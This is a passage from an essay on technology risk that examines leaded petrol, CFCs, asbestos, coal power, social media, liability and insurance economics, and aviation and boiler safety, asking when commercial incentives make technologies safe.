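It can also be hard to say whether a warning was wrong. Margarine's early opponents had little evidence that it damaged health, and their reasons for condemning it had nothing to do with trans fats. But manufacturers later made much of it from partially hydrogenated oils, which contain these fats, and in 2015 the FDA decided that the oils were no longer generally recognised as safe because they contribute to heart disease.

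A warning may later look like a false alarm because people acted on it and prevented the harm. In the 1970s scientists found that nitrites, which protect cured meat against botulism, can form cancer-causing compounds called nitrosamines. American regulators rejected a ban because botulism is often fatal. In 1978 they made bacon producers use less nitrite and add vitamin C or a similar compound to hinder the formation of nitrosamines. According to Hansen and Tickner, nearly all bacon was free of measurable nitrosamines within a year of the start of monitoring, and the nitrite left in cured meat eventually fell to about a fifth of its earlier level. Critics of health scares still listed nitrites among the great unfounded alarms of recent times.

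## Leaded petrol and other commercial technologies that did great harm

The counts of failed drugs and chemicals give every failure the same weight. A painkiller that leaves the market after five years adds one to the total, and so would leaded petrol, which may have lowered the intelligence of a whole generation. Historians know the story of leaded petrol unusually well, including who warned against it and what its makers knew when they put it on sale.

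### The cheapest cure for engine knock

Early car engines suffered from knock, which happens when part of the fuel in a cylinder explodes instead of burning smoothly. Knock wastes power and can damage the engine, and it gets worse as compression increases. But higher compression also gets more work out of each gallon, so a fuel that resisted knock was very valuable to General Motors (GM), which was trailing Ford and wanted to sell more powerful cars. Its research chief, Charles Kettering, and the engineer Thomas Midgley began looking for an additive in 1916. On 9 December 1921 their laboratory found that adding two to four grams of tetraethyl lead to a gallon of petrol prevented knock, at a cost of about a penny.

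People had known for some two thousand years that lead was poisonous. Needleman and Gee's *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* quotes a first-century Greek physician in its title. The chapter belongs to the same European series as Hansen and Tickner's study of false alarms. Herbert Needleman was a leading figure in the later dispute over lead, so he is hardly a neutral historian, but the early warnings come from surviving letters. In 1922 the chemist William Mansfield Clark told the US Public Health Service that lead dust would probably linger at street level on busy roads. The Surgeon General, who headed the service, wrote to ask GM whether anyone had considered the danger. Midgley replied that the company had given it "very serious consideration", although it had no experimental data, and that the average street would probably contain too little lead to detect.

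Lead was one of several ways to prevent engine knock. *Ethyl* (Kovarik 2005), a history based largely on company papers, shows that GM's researchers had studied ethyl alcohol from the start. In October 1921 Midgley drove to an engineers' meeting in a car running on petrol with 30 per cent alcohol, and praised the fuel there. Oil companies were also selling blends with benzene, which prevented knock but causes cancer. Yet in April 1925 Midgley told the American Chemical Society that tetraethyl lead was the only material available for preventing knock, which he knew to be untrue.

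It is harder to say whether alcohol could have replaced lead at a similar price. Alcohol had to make up 10 to 20 per cent of the fuel, and in 1921 Midgley estimated that making it from farm waste would cost two dollars a gallon. Ford later reported a cost of 10 to 20 cents for alcohol. In the 1930s about 2,000 American filling stations sold an alcohol blend called Agrol, but it cost dealers a penny more than leaded petrol, and the factory had closed by 1939. Lead was probably the cheapest choice for the companies, at least while they did not have to pay for its effects on health. In 1923 Midgley calculated that leaded petrol could win a fifth of the market and earn about $36 million a year.

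### The deaths of 1924 and the conference of 1925

GM and Standard Oil of New Jersey set up the Ethyl Corporation in 1924 to sell the lead additive, and the chemical company DuPont, which owned part of GM, helped manufacture it. The companies called the product "ethyl" and kept the word "lead" out of their advertising.

Workers who made tetraethyl lead were in far more danger than drivers who used it, because the workers breathed concentrated vapour. In late October 1924, five men at Standard Oil's plant in Bayway, New Jersey, died within about a week. About 35 others fell ill, and several became so violent or deluded that hospital staff put them in straitjackets. Earlier deaths at the DuPont and GM plants had attracted little notice. Needleman and Gee count at least 11 deaths across the three sites, while Kovarik's highest figure is 19.

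Midgley, who had already given himself lead poisoning, met the press that week, poured the additive over his hands and held an open bottle under his nose for a minute. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online essay from If Anyone Builds It about why people build AI that they think could kill everyone, cites him as an engineer who deluded himself about a danger. Kovarik accuses him and his colleagues of deliberate deceit. Both may be right, since Midgley could have believed that the fuel was safe for the public and still lied about the alternatives.

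GM had paid the US Bureau of Mines to test exhaust fumes from leaded petrol on animals, under a contract that let the company review the results before publication. The day after the fifth Bayway death, the bureau announced that it had found no danger to the public. Alice Hamilton, the country's leading authority on industrial lead poisoning, objected that the bureau had kept the cages well ventilated and let no lead dust build up. New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned the fuel.

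The Surgeon General then called a conference in Washington on 20 May 1925. The companies argued that leaded petrol was essential to American industrial progress, that the dead workers had been careless, and that the public was not at risk. Emery Hayhurst of the Ohio Department of Health, also a paid consultant to the Ethyl Corporation, said that 27 months of public use should have revealed any poisonings but had revealed none. Frank Howard of Ethyl called the additive an "apparent gift of God" and asked whether the country should give it up because some animals had died in experiments. Hamilton and other physicians replied that lead builds up slowly in the body, so two years without visible poisoning proved little, and that the makers should have to show that the fuel was safe. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted that the poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone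 would be using leaded petrol before the public or the government noticed.

Ethyl suspended sales while a committee of medical experts investigated. The committee had about seven months and examined 252 drivers, garage workers and factory workers. Some had changes in their red blood cells, but none had obvious lead poisoning. To judge exposure in the street, the committee relied on an Ethyl laboratory test in which about 70 per cent of the lead seemed to stay in the engine. Kovarik points out that an engine can store lead only for a while, and then more must leave through the exhaust. In January 1926 the committee found "no good grounds" for a ban. It also warned that widespread use might create hazards that such a small, brief study could not detect. It urged the government to keep investigating, but the government never did.

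### Forty years of research by the industry

For the next four decades the lead and motor industries paid for nearly all the research on leaded petrol. Robert Kehoe did much of it. He was Ethyl's medical director and ran a laboratory at the University of Cincinnati that GM, DuPont and Ethyl had founded. He taught that people naturally absorb lead, that the body copes with it, that it is harmless below a certain threshold, and that the public was far below it. He put the threshold at 80 micrograms per decilitre of blood for adults and 60 for children.

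Kehoe's evidence was fundamentally flawed because the people he used for comparison had also been exposed to lead. He first compared men who handled tetraethyl lead with other men in the same factory, found lead in both groups, and concluded that it was normal. Critics pointed out that the second group had been breathing factory air. He then found lead in farmers in a remote Mexican village and took this as confirmation, but their food and utensils also contained lead. If a whole population carries enough of a poison to do damage, comparing its members with each other will hide most of the harm.

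Few people outside the industry could object. According to a panel by Kovarik in Needleman and Gee's chapter, the Federal Trade Commission ordered competitors in 1936 to stop criticising Ethyl petrol, because it was "entirely safe". By then the additive was in at least 70 per cent of American petrol.

The geochemist Clair Patterson made the first serious challenge. He had worked out the age of the Earth from the lead in meteorites, which required keeping out the lead that contaminated everything in his laboratory, including his own hair. He came to suspect that the contamination was everywhere. In a 1965 article, he argued that Americans carried hundreds of times more lead than their pre-industrial ancestors, and that the levels Kehoe called normal were merely typical. The journal asked Kehoe to review the article. Kehoe called Patterson "woefully ignorant" but recommended publication so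 that other scientists could demolish the argument. The Public Health Service then let a long-standing research contract with Patterson lapse, the American Petroleum Institute cancelled another, and trustees of his university asked his department to dismiss him. Later measurements in polar ice and the deep ocean supported him.

Needleman, then a psychiatrist studying children, investigated how ordinary lead exposure affected them. Blood tests reveal mainly recent exposure, so he collected milk teeth, which store lead for years, from more than 2,000 schoolchildren. In 1979 he and his colleagues reported that children with more lead in their teeth had lower IQ scores and did worse at school, after allowing for differences such as social class. The IQ gap between high and low exposure was about five points. Industry representatives called this small, though a shift of that size in the average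 has large effects at the extremes. If scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, taking five points from everyone raises the share below 70 from 2.3 to 4.8 per cent and cuts the share above 130 from 2.3 to 1.0 per cent.

Scientists who had worked with the lead industry accused Needleman of manipulating his data. Official inquiries rejected the charge, and researchers in other countries got similar results.

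### How leaded petrol disappeared

Leaded petrol began to disappear from the United States largely because lead ruins catalytic converters. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required car makers to cut several exhaust gases by 90 per cent, and GM, which had sold its share of Ethyl in 1962, planned to do this with converters. The Environmental Protection Agency also wanted to limit lead to protect health, partly in case someone invented a converter that could tolerate it. The agency ordered a gradual reduction in 1973. Ethyl and DuPont sued and won in 1974, but lost on appeal in 1976, when the court held that the agency did not have to wait for proof of actual harm.

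Between 1976 and 1980, the amount of lead used in American petrol fell by half, and the average American's blood lead fell by 37 per cent. Young children had averaged 16.5 micrograms per decilitre in the mid-1970s, and by 1996 the national average was 3.6. Other sources of lead, such as the solder in food cans, were also declining, so petrol does not explain the whole fall, but evidence from China strongly suggests that it was a major cause. *Important steps to improve translation from medical research to health policy* reports that the share of Shanghai's children with blood lead above 10 micrograms per decilitre fell from 57.8 to 25.7 per cent within a year of the city's phase-out of leaded petrol in 1997.

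Most of Europe had given up leaded petrol by about 2000, and in 2021 Algeria became the last country to stop selling it for cars. Small piston-engined aircraft still burn leaded fuel. *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century* (Chen, Gazze and colleagues, 2025) estimates that leaded petrol released more than nine million tonnes of lead. Much of that lead remains in the soil, where wind and traffic stir it up, so it still makes up 30 to 40 per cent of the lead in London's air.

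### What the damage came to

Later research contradicts Kehoe's threshold. *Low-Level Environmental Lead Exposure and Children's Intellectual Function*, which pools data from several studies, finds lower IQ scores even among children whose blood lead never reached 7.5 micrograms per decilitre, and no sign of a safe level. The first few micrograms per decilitre seem to do the most damage. One study of young children, cited in *Lead exposure from general aviation emissions in the UK*, estimated a loss of 7.4 IQ points as blood lead rose from 0 to 10 micrograms per decilitre, and only 2.5 more between 10 and 30. If that pattern is right, a given amount of lead reduces children's total IQ more when it is spread thinly over many of them than when it is concentrated in a few, and car exhausts spread it very widely.

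The best-known estimate of the total harm is for the US and comes from McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022), *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood*. They combined census figures with blood surveys to estimate how much lead Americans alive in 2015 had in their blood as young children, using sales of leaded petrol to fill in the decades before national surveys began. They then used the known relationship between blood lead and IQ to estimate the IQ loss. By their estimate, more than 170 million people had exceeded 5 micrograms per decilitre, and lead had lowered the population's IQ by a total of about 824 million points, or about 2.6 per person.

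News reports, including the Los Angeles Times' *Half of U.S. adults were exposed to harmful lead levels as kids* (2022), described this as half of American adults. The arithmetic suggests half of the whole population, since a loss of 824 million IQ points at 2.6 per person implies about 317 million people, nearly everyone in the country at the time. Giving the total to nine digits suggests far more precision than the method can provide. Every step of the estimate adds uncertainty, and the blood surveys measured lead from paint, pipes and food as well as petrol. Exposure was highest for people born in the 1960s and 1970s. Later work by McFarland, Reuben and others, described in Duke Today's *20th Century Lead Exposure Damaged American Mental Health* (2024), links lead exposure to higher neuroticism and lower conscientiousness across the population.

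All such estimates depend on observational studies, because nobody can ethically give children lead. Poor families tend to live in older houses and nearer to factories, where exposure to lead is higher, and poverty itself affects school results, so some of the harm attributed to lead could be due to poverty. Chen and colleagues describe studies that address this by using differences in exposure that families did not choose, such as those caused by a change in regulations. In five studies that allow a direct comparison, this approach gave larger estimates of the effect on cognition than ordinary statistical adjustment did. A likely reason is that a single blood test measures long-term exposure poorly, which makes the effect look smaller than it is.

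The largest estimates of lead's harm count deaths from all sources of lead, not just petrol. The Global Burden of Disease study, a regular assessment of what people die of worldwide, attributed about 0.9 million deaths to lead in 2019. *Global health burden and cost of lead exposure in children and adults* (Larsen and Sánchez-Triana, 2023) estimated 5.5 million deaths from heart disease and strokes alone, with a range from 2.3 to 8.3 million. The estimates differ mostly because the lower one includes only deaths that lead causes by raising blood pressure, while the higher one uses studies that link blood lead to cardiovascular deaths by any route. The 2023 paper also estimated the total cost in 2019 at $6 trillion, or 6.9 per cent of world income. About three quarters of this is the value placed on the lives lost, and the rest is future earnings that children will lose because of lower IQ.

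Chen and colleagues, who counted only lost earnings, put the cost of lead exposure at $3.4 trillion a year, or between $0.8 and $4.9 trillion under other assumptions. By 2019 almost every country had stopped using leaded petrol, and much of the exposure came from battery recycling, paint, cookware and contaminated spices, yet people often quote figures like these as the cost of leaded petrol. Nobody has confidently estimated petrol's share. The scale of its harm is better shown by blood lead levels in the 1970s and 1980s, when, according to Chen and colleagues, at least half of the world's people had levels high enough to prompt official action today.

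Leaded petrol therefore did much more harm than good. Its benefit was small because it was only slightly cheaper than the next-best way of preventing engine knock. In 1996 the World Bank estimated that the health savings from phasing it out would be more than ten times the cost of switching.

### CFCs and the bromine near miss

Midgley also led the team that developed CFCs in 1928. Refrigerators at the time used gases such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, which sometimes leaked and killed people. CFCs were neither flammable nor poisonous, so they made refrigeration safer. For more than forty years, nobody had good reason to think they were harmful.

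In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that CFCs would drift up unchanged to the stratosphere, where sunlight would break them apart and release chlorine. Each chlorine atom could then destroy thousands of molecules of ozone, the gas that shields life from ultraviolet light. Manufacturers disputed the theory, and some governments banned CFCs in spray cans while others waited. In 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third. Governments agreed the Montreal Protocol two years later and then phased CFCs out. A NASA-led team later simulated a world without the treaty and found that two thirds of the ozone layer would have disappeared by 2065.

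Paul Crutzen, who shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Molina and Rowland, concluded in his Nobel lecture that mankind had been "extremely lucky" that the industry developed CFCs rather than bromine compounds. Atom for atom, he said, bromine is almost a hundred times as dangerous to ozone as chlorine. If the industry had developed bromine compounds instead, he argued, there would have been an ozone hole everywhere and in all seasons during the 1970s, probably before scientists had the knowledge or the instruments to identify the cause.

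Manufacturers sold bromine compounds of this kind for fire extinguishers, and one saw some use as a refrigerant. But bromine is scarcer and more expensive than chlorine, which gave CFCs an ordinary commercial advantage, so the odds of the worse outcome may have been fairly low. Nobody chose chlorine to protect the ozone layer, though. The safety margin came from the price of a raw material, and it would have disappeared if bromine had been cheaper. It is hard to know how much to infer from escapes of this kind, because only survivors can look back on them.

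### Asbestos

Asbestos is a fibrous mineral that resists fire, and builders and shipyards used millions of tonnes of it. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) dates the first clear warning to 1898, when a British factory inspector described the injuries its dust caused. Britain introduced dust controls for some asbestos factories in 1931. By 1955 there was good evidence that asbestos caused lung cancer. In 1960 doctors in South Africa linked it to mesothelioma, a rare and nearly always fatal cancer, in 33 patients. Many of these patients had lived near asbestos mines but never worked in them.

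American manufacturers helped keep the danger of asbestos quiet. They paid for animal experiments on condition that they could decide what to publish, and in 1935 the president of one company wrote to an executive at another that "the less said about asbestos, the better off we are".

Mesothelioma usually appears 20 to 50 years after a person breathes asbestos fibres. Britain banned the last type of asbestos in 1999, yet two decades later the disease was still killing more than 2,000 people there each year. The World Health Organization attributes more than 200,000 deaths a year worldwide to asbestos at work. Asbestos also saved lives by preventing fires, so its net effect in the early decades is debatable. Its use after 1960 is much harder to defend, because the cancer risk was known by then and substitutes existed for many uses.

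### What the three cases have in common

| | Leaded petrol | CFCs | Asbestos |
|---|---|---|---|
| First clear warning | 1922 | 1974 | 1898 |
| Decisive action | US limits from 1973, last country in 2021 | Treaty in 1987 | British ban in 1999 |
| Who suffered | Nearly everyone, children most | Everyone, through more ultraviolet light | Workers, their families and neighbours |
| Why people missed the harm | No symptoms at ordinary doses | Gas acted in the stratosphere | Cancer came decades later |
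| Who controlled the early evidence | Ethyl and GM | Nobody in particular | Largely the manufacturers |

In all three cases, much of the harm fell on people who neither made nor used the product. A child who lived beside a main road breathed lead whether or not the family owned a car. Nobody could see the damage as it happened. No parent could tell, for example, that a child would have scored three points higher on an IQ test without the lead. The delays were so long that by the time scientists had proved the harm, more was certain to come from the lead already in the soil, the CFCs in the air and the fibres in people's lungs.

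Makers prolonged the harm from lead and asbestos by controlling the evidence, but CFC makers had little to conceal before 1974, since they knew no more about the stratosphere than anyone else. A product can therefore endanger the whole world even when the company selling it is honest. CFCs are also the most encouraging of the three cases, because governments acted 13 years after the first warning, compared with half a century for leaded petrol and a hundred years for a complete British ban on asbestos.

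These features can't be used to estimate how often technologies go badly wrong. The European Environment Agency's second volume of case studies, summarised in its *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), describes most of its cases as "false negatives", meaning that nobody acted on the warnings. The editors chose them for that reason. Nobody writes the histories of harmless products, many of which may also have had effects that were slow to appear and makers who paid for most of the research.

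### Coal power and social media

Leaded petrol is an easy case under the net-harm standard because a substitute could do the same job, but coal power is harder. *Environmental Accounting for Pollution in the United States Economy* (Muller, Mendelsohn and Nordhaus, 2011) compared the damage from each American industry's air pollution in 2002 with its value added (its sales minus the materials and services it buys). It traced six pollutants from about 10,000 sources to the places where people breathed them, and put a price on the resulting illness and early deaths, and on the smaller damage to crops, timber and buildings. Coal-fired power stations did about $53 billion of damage, or 2.2 times their value added. The ratio could be as low as 0.8 or as high as 5.6, depending mainly on how deadly fine particles are and the value placed on a life. The main estimate leaves out climate change.

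Value added measures what the industry's workers, owners and tax collectors received. It omits what electricity was worth to customers beyond the price they paid, which is a very large amount for lighting, refrigeration and hospitals. The comparison therefore doesn't show that American coal power destroyed more than it created. Muller and his colleagues say their result is not an argument for shutting the industry down. It shows that power stations were polluting far too much because they did not pay for the damage. Whether coal power failed the net-harm standard in 2002 depends on what would have replaced it. It was clearly worth having compared with no electricity, but probably not compared with gas or the same power stations fitted with better filters.

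Social media presents a different difficulty, because people's choice to use it suggests that they value it. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues (2023), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, tested this with more than a thousand American college students, using real payments. Users wanted an average of $59 to give up TikTok for four weeks while everyone else stayed on it, and $47 to give up Instagram. Economists usually treat such sums as a measure of how much good a product does. But when the researchers offered to take other students at the same university off the platform too, the average user was willing to pay $28 to have everyone leave TikTok, themselves included, and $10 for Instagram. They concluded that 64 per cent of TikTok's users and 48 per cent of Instagram's would be better off if the platform did not exist.

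This is because being the only person without TikTok is worse than living in a world without it. Each user makes life a little harder for anyone who stays away, which is an externality, and people join partly to escape it. The experiment therefore undermines a common assumption in the argument from past technologies, that a product must do good on balance if people willingly use it. It doesn't prove that social media fails the net-harm standard, since it covered only students, two platforms and a single month, and left out others who benefit, such as small businesses that advertise there.

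### The share of failures and the size of failures

Externalities can also be positive, and most inventions greatly benefit people other than their makers. Nordhaus (2004), in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, estimated how much of the value of innovation goes to the companies that innovate. He reasoned that if they kept the savings from better technology, profits would rise when productivity grew quickly. In American data from 1948 to 2001, profits rose very little at such times. He concluded that innovators capture about 7 per cent of the gains at first, and that this share shrinks by around 20 per cent a year as competitors catch up. Over time, by his estimate, they keep only about 2.2 per cent of the gains. The rest goes mostly to consumers, through lower prices and better products.

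Nordhaus's estimate implies that for every dollar an innovator earns, the rest of society gains about $44, which is some of the best evidence for the optimistic side. However, he did not subtract pollution or ill health, so his data would include the fuel that leaded petrol saved but not the IQ points people lost. Profit is thus a poor measure of a technology's benefit or harm. Midgley's $36 million a year did not indicate how much harm leaded petrol would do, nor do a vaccine maker's early profits indicate how many lives it will save.

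Premise 2, that few economic technologies have done great harm, is about how common such harm is. The net effect of technology also depends on the size of the benefits and harms. Suppose that 98 of 100 technologies each bring society 1 unit of benefit and the other two each do 60 units of harm. Only 2 per cent are harmful, but the benefits total 98 units and the harms 120, a net loss of 22. In this example, the net effect is negative whenever the two harmful technologies each do more than 49 units of harm.

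The real total is almost certainly positive. American income per person roughly tripled over the period that Nordhaus studied, which is a much larger change than even the yearly loss from all lead, which Larsen and Sánchez-Triana put at 6.9 per cent of income. But a supporter has to compare the sizes of the gains and losses to reach this conclusion, because the 2 per cent figure would be the same whether each failure caused a loss of 6 units or 6,000.

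Rare, very large losses are also easy to miss. Someone who picked 20 of those 100 technologies at random would have about a 64 per cent chance of missing both harmful ones. They would then report a perfect safety record, even though the 100 technologies together had left society worse off.

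## When commercial incentives make a technology safe

Premise 4 credits commercial incentives with the good record of most technologies. Leaded petrol shows that these incentives can fail badly, so supporters of the premise need to explain when the incentives work.

### How a company can profit from safety

Customers may avoid a product they think is dangerous, or pay extra for a safer one. An accident can also damage a company's reputation and reduce sales of its other products. Courts can order the company to compensate people it has injured. If it is insured against such claims, the insurer may charge more for a badly run factory or refuse to cover it. Governments can put a price on harm directly, through taxes, fines or permits. Since 1995, for example, many American power stations have needed a permit for every ton of sulphur dioxide they emit.

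Customers and reputation can make a company careful without help from the law, but only if people find out about the danger. The other commercial incentives for safety depend on courts or regulators. A product whose safety is credited to the market may therefore also owe a good deal of it to the law.

### Users and bystanders

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, argued in an online discussion that how much damage an unsafe technology does depends largely on who gets hurt. If flying is dangerous enough to outweigh what a flight is worth to passengers, they will stop flying. Otherwise they will keep flying and be better off on average, even though some of them will die. Either way, aeroplanes don't make the world much worse. For an unsafe technology to do that, most of the harm has to fall on bystanders, who can't opt out of a risk such as a virus escaping from a laboratory.

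The argument assumes that users know roughly how dangerous a product is, that they can easily give it up, and that their choices show what is good for them. The experiment with students on TikTok and Instagram gave some reason to doubt the last assumption.

Garfinkel also claimed that even harm to bystanders tends not to last if it comes from safety failures. The more often a technology fails, the less anyone wants to build or use it. Preventing failures is also largely an engineering problem, and everyone involved has some reason to solve it. He worried more about technologies that harm bystanders while working as intended. Leaded petrol, for example, released lead from engines that were working properly, so engineers had no malfunction to fix. He allowed one exception to his claim about failures, which is that people might lose the ability to change a technology early on, for instance because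 it had killed everyone.

Another participant agreed with the principle but thought Garfinkel was too optimistic about competition. During the Cold War, American officials accepted a higher risk of accidents to keep nuclear-armed bombers in the air, and in 1968 one of the bombers crashed in Greenland. Denmark, which governed Greenland, had declared itself free of nuclear weapons, but it could neither enforce this nor offer the Americans a safer substitute. The same participant doubted that safety is mainly a matter of engineering. In the accident histories the participant had read, including Chernobyl, better management could usually have prevented the disaster even when better engineering could not. The participant admitted that these histories were not a representative sample.

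Garfinkel replied that competition can have this effect, but only if several conditions hold at once. The technology must offer each user a large enough benefit at a small enough personal risk, it must greatly endanger other people, and its safety must improve slowly. He thought weapons of mass destruction met these conditions unusually well. But leaded petrol, an ordinary consumer product, came close to meeting them too.

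### A precaution worth $90 million

A company can have some reason to be careful, but not enough. Suppose a chemical plant has a 1 per cent chance, over its working life, of an accident that would do $10 billion of damage. A precaution costing $40 million would cut the chance to 0.1 per cent. Expected harm would fall from $100 million to $10 million, a saving of $90 million, so the precaution is well worth buying. Whether the company buys it depends on how much of that $90 million the company itself would save.

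| The company's position | Its expected saving | Does it buy the precaution? |
|---|---|---|
| It would bear all the harm | $90 million | Yes |
| It would bear a fifth, and the rest would fall on people who cannot claim | $18 million | No |
| It is liable for everything but has only $2 billion to lose | $18 million | No |
| It could pay for everything, but victims have a one-in-five chance of proving that it was responsible | $18 million | No |

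The second row is a plain externality. The third is the judgment-proof problem, named after the legal term for someone who is not worth suing. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the standard account. Someone with $30,000 will treat an accident that does $100,000 of damage like one that does $30,000, because either would take everything they have. In Shavell's model, the best level of care for society is the *x* that minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*L*, where *p*(*x*) is the chance of an accident and *L* is the loss. A risk-neutral company with assets *y* smaller than *L* will minimise *x* + *p*(*x*)*y* instead. The company in the example above would need at least $4.4 billion in assets for the precaution to be worth its cost.

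Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, distinguish the judgment-proof company, which cannot pay, from the "disappearing defendant", which is not caught. The last row of the table is a case of the disappearing defendant. If one offender in five is caught, courts can restore the incentive to take care by awarding five times the damage, but this does not work against a company that could not pay for the damage even once.

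Limited assets can also lead a company to build something that should not exist. Suppose the plant would earn $45 million before the cost of precautions and accidents, and nobody else gains from it. Society would then expect to lose $5 million on the plant with the precaution and $55 million without it, so nobody should build it. But a company with $2 billion to lose has an expected accident cost of only $20 million, so it builds the plant without the precaution and expects to make $25 million. In Shavell's own example, an electricity company has only $100 million to lose, so it builds a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars of damage. Governments have sometimes written such a limit into law. In 1957 Congress capped the American nuclear industry's liability for an accident at $560 million, because companies were unwilling to build reactors without a cap.

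The problem is a little milder if courts hold a company liable only when it has been negligent. A company that buys the precaution is then not liable at all, so in the example the precaution becomes worthwhile at $4 billion of assets instead of $4.4 billion.

Insurance can solve the problem or make it worse. If the company had to insure against the full $10 billion, a fair premium would be $100 million without the precaution and $10 million with it, so the company would gladly spend $40 million on the precaution to save $90 million. But this works only if the insurer can check that the precaution was taken. An insurer can see whether a factory has sprinklers, but it may not be able to tell how well the operators are trained. If the premium is the same either way, the company gains nothing from the precaution and no longer risks its own $2 billion. The company also wouldn't buy full coverage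 by choice, because the lower premium and the precaution together cost $50 million, while its expected loss is only $20 million if it does nothing and stays uninsured.

Governments can therefore make insurance compulsory, or require companies to have enough assets to pay for an accident. Shavell (2005) points out in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that both policies may shut out small companies whose work would have been worth the risk. Safety rules make a company take precautions whatever its assets, but the regulator has to know which precautions are worthwhile. A tax on expected harm would also work, since the company would pay before any accident, but someone would have to estimate the chance of one.

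### Airliners

Commercial aviation is the best example in support of premise 4. Passengers bear most of the danger, crashes are widely reported, and investigators usually find the cause. According to MIT News' *Study: Flying keeps getting safer*, which describes work by Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra, the worldwide death rate fell from one per 350,000 passenger boardings in 1968–1977 to one per 13.7 million in 2018–2022, about a 39-fold drop. The risk has roughly halved every decade.

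The airlines' trade association, the International Air Transport Association (IATA), counts flights instead of boardings. IATA (2026) recorded 51 accidents in 38.7 million flights in 2025. Eight of them were fatal, killing 394 people on board. Transportation Today's *Airline accidents drop compared to 2024* quotes the association's head, Willie Walsh, as saying there was one fatal accident for every 5.6 million flights from 2021 to 2025, compared with one for every 3.5 million from 2012 to 2016. Single years are a poor guide, since IATA's *Safety Report* (2026) lists only one fatal accident in 2023, compared with the eight in 2025. The rate for accidents of every kind has hardly changed, averaging 1.27 per million flights over the past five years and 1.31 over the past ten.

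It's much harder to establish how much of this improvement came from customers alone. Barnett credits better technology, such as collision-warning systems, along with training and the work of regulators and accident investigators. But his study mainly measured the trend and did not try to explain it. Even the technology came partly through law, because Congress ordered American airlines to install collision-warning systems after two aircraft collided over a Los Angeles suburb in 1986, killing 82 people.

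Differences between countries also suggest that demand from passengers is not enough to make flying safe. Barnett and Reig Torra sorted countries into three groups by safety record. Between 2018 and 2022, deaths per boarding were 36.5 times as high in the worst group as in the best. Yet airlines everywhere buy aircraft from the same few manufacturers, and passengers everywhere want safe flights. Some of the gap may still come from the market, because richer passengers can pay more for safety, but richer countries also have better-funded regulators.

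In 1988, the economists Severin Borenstein and Martin Zimmerman tried to measure directly how much market pressure contributes to airline safety. They found that an American airline's shares fell after a serious accident, but by much less than the accident cost society. Passengers hardly seemed to react to accidents before 1978, when the government stopped controlling fares and routes, and the evidence for later years was inconclusive. The government kept its safety rules after 1978, and flying continued to get safer while airlines competed harder on price. Competition evidently doesn't have to erode safety if the law sets a minimum standard.

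The falling death rate also leaves out some bystanders. Barnett and Reig Torra estimated separately that about 1,200 people in the United States died between June 2020 and February 2021 from chains of Covid-19 infection that began on passenger planes. Most of them had not flown but caught the virus from someone who had. By comparison, crashes and attacks killed 153 passengers in the two safer groups of countries over five years.

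### Steam boilers

Nineteenth-century boilers exploded often enough to allow a rough comparison between liability, private insurance and state inspection. Explosions on American steamboats mostly harmed passengers and crew, and newspapers reported them, yet they kept happening. Congress first relied largely on liability, with an 1838 law that treated a burst boiler as evidence of the owner's negligence. The law also required inspections, but it achieved little because owners paid the inspectors and it set no standard for a safe boiler. In 1852 Congress limited boiler pressure, required boilers to pass a test, and set up a federal inspection service that also licensed engineers. Deaths from explosions fell sharply in the following years.

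In 1865 the steamboat *Sultana* blew up on the Mississippi with more than 2,000 people aboard, most of them Union soldiers returning from prison camps, and more than a thousand died. Her captain, who owned a share in the boat, had settled for a quick patch on a leaking boiler because a full repair would have cost him the army's payment for carrying the men. He died in the disaster, so even the risk to his own life had not made him careful enough.

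On land, American law left factory boilers mostly unregulated, and insurers inspected them instead. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, examined the boilers it insured and commonly spent more on inspections than on claims. If Shavell is right, insurance should work particularly well for boilers, because an inspector can examine and test them.

But nobody had to buy insurance, and an uninsured boiler might never be inspected. Courts at the time also seldom made employers pay for the deaths of workers, so owners lost less from an explosion than the victims did. In 1905 a boiler explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people. The state introduced compulsory boiler rules in 1907 and other states followed, many using a model code that American mechanical engineers published in 1915. Explosions became rare over the following decades.

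Insurance clearly made some boilers safer before the state required it, and state rules then covered the owners who had no insurance. Their effects are hard to separate any further because insurers' engineers helped develop the standards, many states accepted an insurer's inspection as proof that a boiler complied, and boiler-making was improving anyway.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing had strong commercial reasons to avoid the crashes of the 737 MAX. It launched the aircraft in 2011 to compete with a more economical Airbus. The new engines were larger and sat further forward, which changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added software that could push the nose down. The software relied on a single sensor at a time, and the pilots' manual didn't mention the software. Boeing also wanted to spare airlines the expense of training pilots in a simulator, and had promised Southwest Airlines $1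 million off each plane if its pilots needed that training. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor readings triggered the software on two flights, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

Boeing put its losses from the crisis at roughly $20 billion. American regulators value preventing a death at around $10 million, which would value the lives lost at about $3.5 billion. By this measure, Boeing lost several times the value of the harm, so it had enough financial reason to prevent the crashes. It may have thought a crash very unlikely. A company's losses also fall mainly on its shareholders, while managers answer for this year's costs and delivery dates. Boeing's chief executive lost his job, but he left with about $60 million in shares and pension benefits.

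The regulator failed too. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had delegated much of the plane's certification to Boeing employees, and Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the agency about the software. After the first crash, an FAA analysis estimated that the fleet would suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if the fault wasn't fixed. The agency warned pilots but let the plane keep flying, and airlines and passengers kept using it.

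Regulators around the world grounded the plane only after the second crash, and the grounding caused much of Boeing's loss. Boeing then redesigned the software, and the plane returned to American service at the end of 2020. This case fits Garfinkel's claim that safety failures get engineered away, but the commercial incentive worked only after two crashes, and largely because regulators had grounded the plane.

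### Tobacco and other slow harms

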